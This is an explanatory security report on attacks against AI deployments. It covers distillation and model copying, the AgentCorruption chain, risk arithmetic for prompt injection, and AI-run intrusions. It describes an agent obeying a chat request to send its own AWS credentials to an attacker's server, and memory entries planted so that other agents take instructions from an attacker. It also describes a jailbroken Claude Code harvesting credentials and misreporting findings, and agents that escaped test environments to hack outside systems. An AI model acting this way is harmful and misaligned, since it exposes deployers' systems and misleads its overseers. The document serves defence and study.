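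The results so far are mixed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that models trained on altered reasoning performed worse than models trained on the original. But such changes leave visible flaws in the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could make a model switch languages partway through an English maths problem, or produce meaningless fragments, and still reach the right answer. A test that marks only final answers would record no harm to the customer, even though the reasoning had become unreadable. The paper proposes a method intended to keep the reasoning fluent and gives an example with a cleaner result.

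These methods suit providers that publish their models' full reasoning. They are less useful to a company that already hides it, and they don't protect against someone copying a model who wants only the grades it gives.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that can help a provider prove copying it couldn't prevent. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Text from other sources falls in the favoured half about 50% of the time. A copier's model trained on enough watermarked text may also come to slightly favour the same tokens.

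Suppose 52% of the suspected copy's tokens fall in the favoured half. For n independent tokens, the standard deviation of that share is √(0.25/n).

| Tokens tested | Standard deviation | Chance of 52% or more without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | About 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | About 1 in 30,000 |

Tokens in real text aren't fully independent, so an investigator would want a larger sample, but anyone who can query the suspected model can collect one.

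Unlike any control on accounts, a watermark stays in the text when somebody resells a conversation. Watermarking needs some freedom in word choice, but an account number has only one correct form and a line of code may have few. Coding was among the skills the 2026 copiers wanted most. A watermark is also ambiguous evidence, because people publish Claude's answers on the web, where another developer could collect them without opening a false account.

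A provider can fingerprint a suspected copy by asking it questions that the provider's own model answers in unusual ways. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, though two models may make the same mistake because they trained on the same web pages. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the reasoning of proprietary and open models and concluded that the comparison could not establish distillation.

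Anthropic instead based its accusations on account and network records, which can identify who collected the answers. A watermark could help show that a particular model had trained on them.

### Sharing evidence between companies

Each company sees only part of a campaign, so companies could detect more by sharing what they know. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has also begun helping its members exchange information. CNAS noted in June that xAI, a large American developer, was not a member of the Forum, and recommended admitting routers as well.

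CNAS suggests a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from suspicious prompts or other signals. If two members submit the same hash, they know they have received the same prompt or signal, and neither has to show the other a customer's text. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material.

American law makes companies cautious about sharing information on distillation. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat indicators, but information about distillation doesn't clearly qualify. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, but it is unclear how far this exception covers sharing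 across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on both questions.

The antitrust concern is substantive because a group of leading developers that jointly decides which customers look suspicious could also shut out a legitimate rival. CNAS's proposal would reduce that risk by excluding commercially sensitive information and the personal details of legitimate users.

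### Government action and the law

On 22 April 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying. The next day, the White House published a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time.

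In October, two House members, one from each party, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of open models. The earlier bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

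Just Security regards AI companies' own defences as triage, because a company caught copying a model loses little more than some accounts. It recommends sanctions in stages. The US government would first put the copying companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, then bar American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and finally block their assets and dealings with Americans. At each stage, the government would tell them what they had to do to have the measures lifted.

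The first stage has a poor precedent. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes a campaign to Zhipu in the summer of 2026. CNAS points out that the department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as a controlled export. The later stages would hurt more, but Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

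Private lawsuits face difficulties too. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that Google calls distillation theft of intellectual property, but trade-secret law may not cover answers that a provider sells to the public. A contract claim is simpler, because Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. But those terms bind only the people who accepted them, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may not have. Providers can also sue the resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen credentials to sell access to its AI services. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and CNAS cites the case to show how hard such networks are to reach.

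### The case against strict controls

Researchers also use distillation, as the Allen Institute for AI did in developing its open model Olmo 3. A student who collects 50,000 answers to study a model's political bias may send the same kind of repetitive traffic as someone trying to copy the model. If the provider closes the account, the student is less able than a large company to regain access.

Strict controls can also protect providers from ordinary competition. Anthropic's ban on developing competing models applies to a paying American start-up operating under its own name, as well as to a Chinese company using false accounts. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run sensitive filters for hacking and biology, but called its limits on AI development the "damaging part" of the release. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up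 developers who build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. It also says the limits are narrow and should not affect most AI research.

Another argument against strict controls is that providers are themselves accused of training their models on other people's work. News organisations and artists are suing them over it, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale". Anthropic says that distillation itself is legitimate, and that it objects to false accounts, the evasion of its regional restrictions and copies without safeguards. Just Security adds that American courts can hold AI companies responsible if they infringed copyright, and that the government still has its own security interest in acting.

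Anthropic's reply justifies closing fraudulent accounts and cancelling stolen keys. It is a weaker justification for acting against a customer who openly buys answers and trains a rival model on them. In that case, the provider relies mainly on its terms of service, and AI companies may have broken many websites' terms when they collected their own training data.

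## How the vectors combine and which controls stop which

An intruder can use one vector to gain access to another. Injected text can lead an agent to reveal a credential, and if that credential grants more access than the agent needed, the intruder can use it on systems unrelated to the agent's work. On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published a demonstration of such a chain, which it called AgentCorruption. It targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service on which customers run their own AI agents.

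### AgentCorruption

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, one chat message to one public agent was enough to obtain its AWS credentials. Those credentials then gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region (a region is a group of Amazon's data centres). Each step worked because something that a deployer might reasonably assume turned out to be false:

1. A deployer might assume that strangers can only talk to a public agent. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for sending web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled. It did.
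2. The agent's machine should give credentials only to the agent's own software. Each AgentCore agent has a small virtual machine to itself, where a local service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role, meaning its set of permissions in AWS. That service had no way of knowing that a stranger was behind the request.
3. Separate machines should keep agents apart. But the credentials also worked outside the machine, so the researchers could carry on from their own computer.
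4. An agent's role should cover only that agent. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region. It let the researchers list the other agents, download their source code, call internal agents that nobody had intended for the public, read users' private conversations and collect API keys for other services.
5. An intruder should lose access once the stolen credentials expire, which takes a matter of hours. By then the researchers could have written entries into other agents' long-term memory, which made those agents take instructions from a page the researchers controlled. Such entries outlast the credentials, and an employee would still seem to be talking to the company's usual assistant.

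This was a direct prompt injection, since the person chatting wrote the instruction. That person was entitled to use the agent but not to have its credentials. The demonstration shows how far the damage could spread if a carefully built public agent complied with such a request. It doesn't measure how often one would comply, because the researchers wrote the agent themselves.

AWS confirms the second step on its own pages. *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the local service that gives the machine temporary credentials for tasks such as reading stored files. In its security advice, AWS warns that any code or person inside the machine can obtain the role's credentials, and tells customers to limit the role carefully. Cornelißen likewise argues that the damage would have stayed with a single agent if that agent had had its own narrow role.

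### AWS's response

Zenity told AWS about the exposed credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the credential service, which made the credentials harder to steal. AWS closed the first report in April as "informative". When Zenity checked again on 22 June, the role had not changed.

By 29 September, AWS had cut back the role's permissions, and an agent with the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch keys from the account's store of secrets. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change, but AWS had known about the role for more than five months by 29 September.

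AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability, and a spokesperson told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". The documentation supports AWS on the credentials, but it is a weaker defence of the role. Customers who don't choose a role get the default, and only those who go looking for the warning on another page will see it. AWS eventually narrowed the default role, which suggests that the old one was broader than agents needed.

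Zenity had a commercial interest in the subject, as it had announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before its first report to AWS (Zenity, 2025). But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found much the same weakness in a toolkit that helps developers set up AgentCore agents. It warned that the role the toolkit created automatically could let an attacker read other agents' memory, which holds their conversations with users. According to the cloud security company Aviatrix, AWS responded to an April 2026 analysis of the toolkit by adding a warning that the default roles were only for development and testing.

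An attacker may not need to persuade a model. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, September 2026) reported two flaws in the software development kit that developers use to build AgentCore agents. These could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials from there. A model that refused every suspicious request would not have closed that route, but a role with fewer permissions would have reduced what an attacker could do with the credentials.

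KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that at its annual conference in December, AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent. This should make it easier to give each agent its own permissions and to see which agent did what. Deployers must still decide what each identity may do.

### The chain as a product of probabilities

A chain of steps succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is a product. Suppose a criminal wants to steal a confidential letter from the wholesaler by sending an email to its office assistant. Within a given year, four things have to happen:

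- A: a hostile email arrives, and the assistant reads it.
- F: the model follows the instructions in it.
- R: the assistant's permissions reach a confidential letter.
- L: the letter can leave the firm.

The probability of a theft is then

P(theft) = P(A) × P(F | A) × P(R | A, F) × P(L | A, F, R)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor, for instance, is the chance that the model follows the instructions, given that it has read them. The formula is exact, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account.

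With invented probabilities of 50%, 10%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a theft is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6% a year. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what four controls would do if the wholesaler introduced them one at a time.

| Factor | Control | Without it | With it | Chance of theft with this control alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the email arrives | A stricter spam filter | 50% | 25% | 1.8% |
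| F: the model follows it | A more resistant model and an injection probe | 10% | 2% | 0.7% |
| R: permissions reach a letter | A separate mailbox for suppliers' mail, the only one the assistant can read | 80% | 20% | 0.9% |
| L: the letter can leave | Mail only to saved addresses, and no images from outside websites | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |

If the wholesaler introduced all four and each worked as well in combination as alone, the chance would fall to 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01%, or about once in 10,000 years.

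The wholesaler can't measure most of these factors, but it can often tell which are close to 100%. Three were in AgentCorruption, because anyone could send text to a public agent, the default role reached all the other agents, and a tool for web requests could send the credentials out. The only protection left was the chance that the model would refuse. AWS lowered the third factor by narrowing the role, which helps even when a model complies.

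A deployer can also look for a factor it can bring close to zero. If the assistant showed plain-text summaries and couldn't send anything, the last factor would be almost zero however badly the model behaved.

### Why the factors depend on one another

The figure of 0.01% is almost certainly too low, because one control can change how well the next one works. The emails a filter misses are probably more dangerous than those it catches, and a firm ignores this difference if it multiplies the filter's success rate from one test by the model's from another.

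Suppose the wholesaler receives 100 hostile emails in a year. Ninety are crude copies of old attacks, and ten are from people who have tested their wording on the same model. The filter catches 81 of the crude emails but only one of the other ten.

| | Crude emails | Skilled emails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that the model follows one | 1% | 30% | 3.9% on average |
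| Expected number followed, no filter | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Left after the filter | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Expected number followed, with the filter | 0.09 | 2.7 | 2.79 |

The filter removes 82% of the emails but only 28% of the successful attacks. Multiplying the 18 remaining emails by the original average of 3.9% gives 0.7 expected successes, about a quarter of the true figure. The formula is still correct, but this calculation uses the model's average from before the filter, and the filter has changed which emails the model reads.

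Two factors can also have the same cause. The agent in AgentCorruption used one tool both to fetch its credentials and to send them out. A deployer who counted fetching and sending as separate obstacles would have overestimated how well the credentials were protected.

An intruder's early success can also make later attacks easier. Once the researchers had altered an agent's memory, the hostile text appeared in every later conversation, so the first factor rose to nearly 100%. The agent may also trust its own memory more than an email, which would raise the second factor.

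Dependence sometimes helps the defender. If a probe flags one hostile email and the wholesaler responds by suspending the assistant's tokens, the other emails in the same campaign will fail too, including those that would have fooled the model. This works only if somebody acts on the warning, which is harder for a small firm with no security staff.

### Controls against vectors

The four factors describe only an injection. The table compares the main controls across all four vectors.

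| Control | Compromised credentials | Over-scoped access | Prompt injection into tool use | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Shorten the thief's access | No effect | No effect on a hijacked agent | Almost no effect |
| Tokens bound to a private key | Stop most use of copied tokens | No effect | No effect on a hijacked agent | Little effect |
| Credential broker | Leaves fewer copies to steal | No effect, unless it also enforces rules | Stops the agent revealing a key, but not using it | No effect |
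| Narrow scopes | Limit the damage | Remove the excess | Limit the damage | No effect |
| Rules for tool calls | No effect on a thief who goes straight to the service | Limit the agent's use of the excess | Block calls that break the rules | No effect |
| Injection training and probes | No effect | No effect | Make success less likely | No effect |
| Fixed plans, as in CaMeL | No effect | Limit the agent's use of the excess | Block added actions, but not all false data | No effect |
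| Approval by a person | Helps only if the service itself asks | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Quotas and spending limits | Cap the bill for a stolen model key | Cap repeated harm | Cap repeated harm | Raise the cost |
| Detection across accounts | May reveal stolen keys in resellers' hands | No effect | Little effect | The main way to discover copying |
| Logs and alerts | Speed up revocation, but can contain keys | Show which permissions nobody uses | Help to find and undo the damage | Necessary for detection |

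The table has no row for security rules in the system prompt because they don't reliably stop anything. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, under which a system blocks every action that nobody has expressly allowed. If the wholesaler writes "never export the customer table" in the prompt, the model will usually follow the instruction, but a database key without export permission blocks the export even if the model attempts it.

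#### Short-lived tokens and a hijacked agent

Short token lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a copied token, but they don't stop prompt injection. In a prompt injection the attacker never holds a token, because the assistant's software attaches a fresh one, correctly signed if required, to any tool call the model proposes.

AgentCorruption moved from prompt injection to compromised credentials. The injection lasted for a single message, and the credential the researchers copied expired within hours, but in that time they could collect API keys for other services, which often last much longer. The security of a temporary credential therefore depends partly on whether it gives access to longer-lived ones.

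AWS warns specifically about API keys and fixed tokens that several agents share. If one agent leaks a shared key, anyone who finds it can act as any of those agents until the deployer has replaced the key in all of them. For the wholesaler, this would be a reason not to give a second assistant the database key that the first already uses, even though sharing it saves ten minutes of setup.

#### Injection filters and a stolen key

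In October 2026, an intruder used credentials from the AWS account of Qubole, a data-platform company, to enter its customers' cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) tracks the activity from 14 to 26 October. The customers had created roles that trusted Qubole's account, so AWS let the intruder take on those roles. In several accounts, the intruder listed what was there, collected settings and secrets, read stored data and tested further credentials.

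None of those steps requires a language model to read anything, so an injection filter would not have detected them. A company could lose data this way even if its agents resisted injected text. The attack resembles the Drift thefts of 2025, except that the intruder used a supplier's standing access instead of tokens.

#### Narrow scopes and extraction

Narrow scopes help against three of the four vectors, and they work without anyone having to recognise an attack. AWS recommends checking each agent's recorded activity for permissions it doesn't use, and setting a ceiling on the permissions of every agent's role. The ceiling still applies if somebody later widens the agent's own permissions to get a task finished.

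Narrow API permissions don't help against model extraction, because someone copying a model only needs permission to send it questions and read the answers, which is the service the provider sells. If an account has no other permissions, they can't be narrowed further without making the account useless.

The one partial exception is a stolen key. If the wholesaler's key for the model provider works with only one inexpensive model, a reseller can't use it to copy the provider's best model. A spending limit on the account would also reduce how many answers a reseller could collect. AWS previewed such limits for the models on its Bedrock service in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies.

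#### Logs that hold secrets

A deployer needs logs to notice an attack, but those logs can contain credentials for an intruder to steal. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* describes an alert, based on logged prompts, for attempts to make an agent reveal its credentials. Elastic advises investigators to check whether the agent revealed any. If it did, a log of its replies will also contain them, and anyone who can read that log will have them.

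Real intruders have found keys in logs, as they did at NEAR AI. In AgentCorruption, the directory of logs alone gave the researchers a list of the region's agents.

Another kind of alert needs much less sensitive material. AgentCore agents normally call only a few AWS services, for running models, managing agents and recording activity. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* raises an alert when an agent's role calls a service it has never used before, a strong sign that somebody has taken its credentials. The rule requires a record of which role called which service, but not the conversation. It works better for an agent with a narrow job, because unusual behaviour stands out more.

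Deployers will often want to keep the conversations anyway, to work out how an attack happened or undo its effects. They can reduce the danger by using software to remove anything that looks like a key before storing the text, letting only a few people read it, and deleting it after a set time.

### Intrusions run with AI

An intruder can also use an AI agent to carry out the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude Code for most of the work. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

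Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. This was jailbreaking rather than indirect prompt injection, because the users themselves deceived the model.

Stolen credentials were central to the campaign. Once inside a system, Claude collected usernames and passwords, tested what each one opened, and used them to go further. It looked for the accounts with the most privileges and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The thief in the Drift case had also searched stolen data for more credentials, but here a model did much of the searching and testing, faster than people could.

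Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside security researchers criticised the report for giving them almost nothing to check. It contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses or files that defenders use to search their systems for the same intruder. Some doubted that the attackers had got such reliable work out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second.

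The lack of indicators makes the attribution hard to assess from outside, but Anthropic was well placed to see what Claude did because the requests passed through its own service. The estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work is weaker because it depends on how one counts. People made only a few decisions, such as which organisations to attack and whether to use a stolen credential, but these may have mattered more than hundreds of automated steps. Even if the estimate is right, the campaign might still have failed without skilled operators.

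Less skilled attackers ran a campaign that Amazon's threat intelligence team described in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. According to Amazon, they got in by guessing weak passwords on devices that were open to the internet and didn't require a second form of authentication, not by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. When they met better-defended systems, they generally moved on to easier ones.

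Amazon's case is more useful for a firm like the wholesaler, which a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to single out. AI let people with modest skills attack on a scale that would once have required a team, but the victims had an old weakness, and a second login step would have stopped most of the attacks. Both campaigns used much weaker models than those available by the end of 2026, so intruders may now be more capable than Claude's mistakes in 2025 and the Fortinet attackers' difficulties with well-defended systems suggest. The agents that got out of their developers' test environments in 2026 and hacked outside systems show how much AI's abilities have advanced.

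### What AI makes cheaper

Each vector has preconditions, and AI lowers the cost of some more than others.

| Vector | Cheaper with AI | Largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised credentials | Searching stolen material for keys and testing what they open | The key must still be valid, and must work for someone other than its owner |
| Over-scoped access | Finding out what a token permits | The unnecessary permission must exist |
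| Prompt injection into tool use | Writing and improving many versions of a hostile text | The agent must read the text and have a tool that can do harm |
| Model extraction | Writing the queries and cleaning up the answers | The copier needs long access to the model and enough chips for training |

Strong evidence supports the left-hand column. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improved its injections through practice, and Zhipu used Claude to clean up training material. The PocketOS agent found and used an overlooked token without an attacker's direction, which suggests that an intruder's agent could do the same deliberately.

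Some steps already took so little effort that AI changes little. Anyone could email the office manager in 2022, for example. For prompt injection, AI does more to improve each attempt than to make it easier to send. A criminal can now use AI to write a different, plausible email to every firm on a list, when previously only a valuable target would have justified the work.

In the wholesaler's example, AI would mostly raise the first two factors. Suppose cheaper attacks increase the chance that a hostile email arrives from 50% to 90%, and better wording doubles the chance that the model follows it, from 10% to 20%. With the wholesaler's original permissions, the yearly chance of a theft rises from 3.6% to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 13%. If the assistant can read only suppliers' mail and write only to saved addresses, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.36%. That is a tenth of the original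 risk, even against the stronger attacker. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation again assumes that the two controls work as well together as separately.)

This is a good reason to start with what an agent can reach and where its data can go, since the deployer decides both and the attacker's skill affects them less. Skill still matters because permissions protect a system only if the software enforcing them has no exploitable flaw, and AI makes such flaws easier to find. An attacker who took control of an agent's sandbox through flaws like the two in AgentCore's development kit would not need the model to follow their instructions, and a flaw in the service behind the agent could give an attacker access that the agent's narrow token doesn't allow.

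AI also shortens the time a defender has to respond. An agent that makes several requests per second could search a small firm's mailbox for passwords and test them before anyone had read the first alert. Defenders would therefore need an automatic response, such as having the mail server suspend the assistant's token as soon as the assistant starts to download the whole mailbox. An occasional false alarm would leave the office manager without the assistant's help with the mail until someone restored its access.
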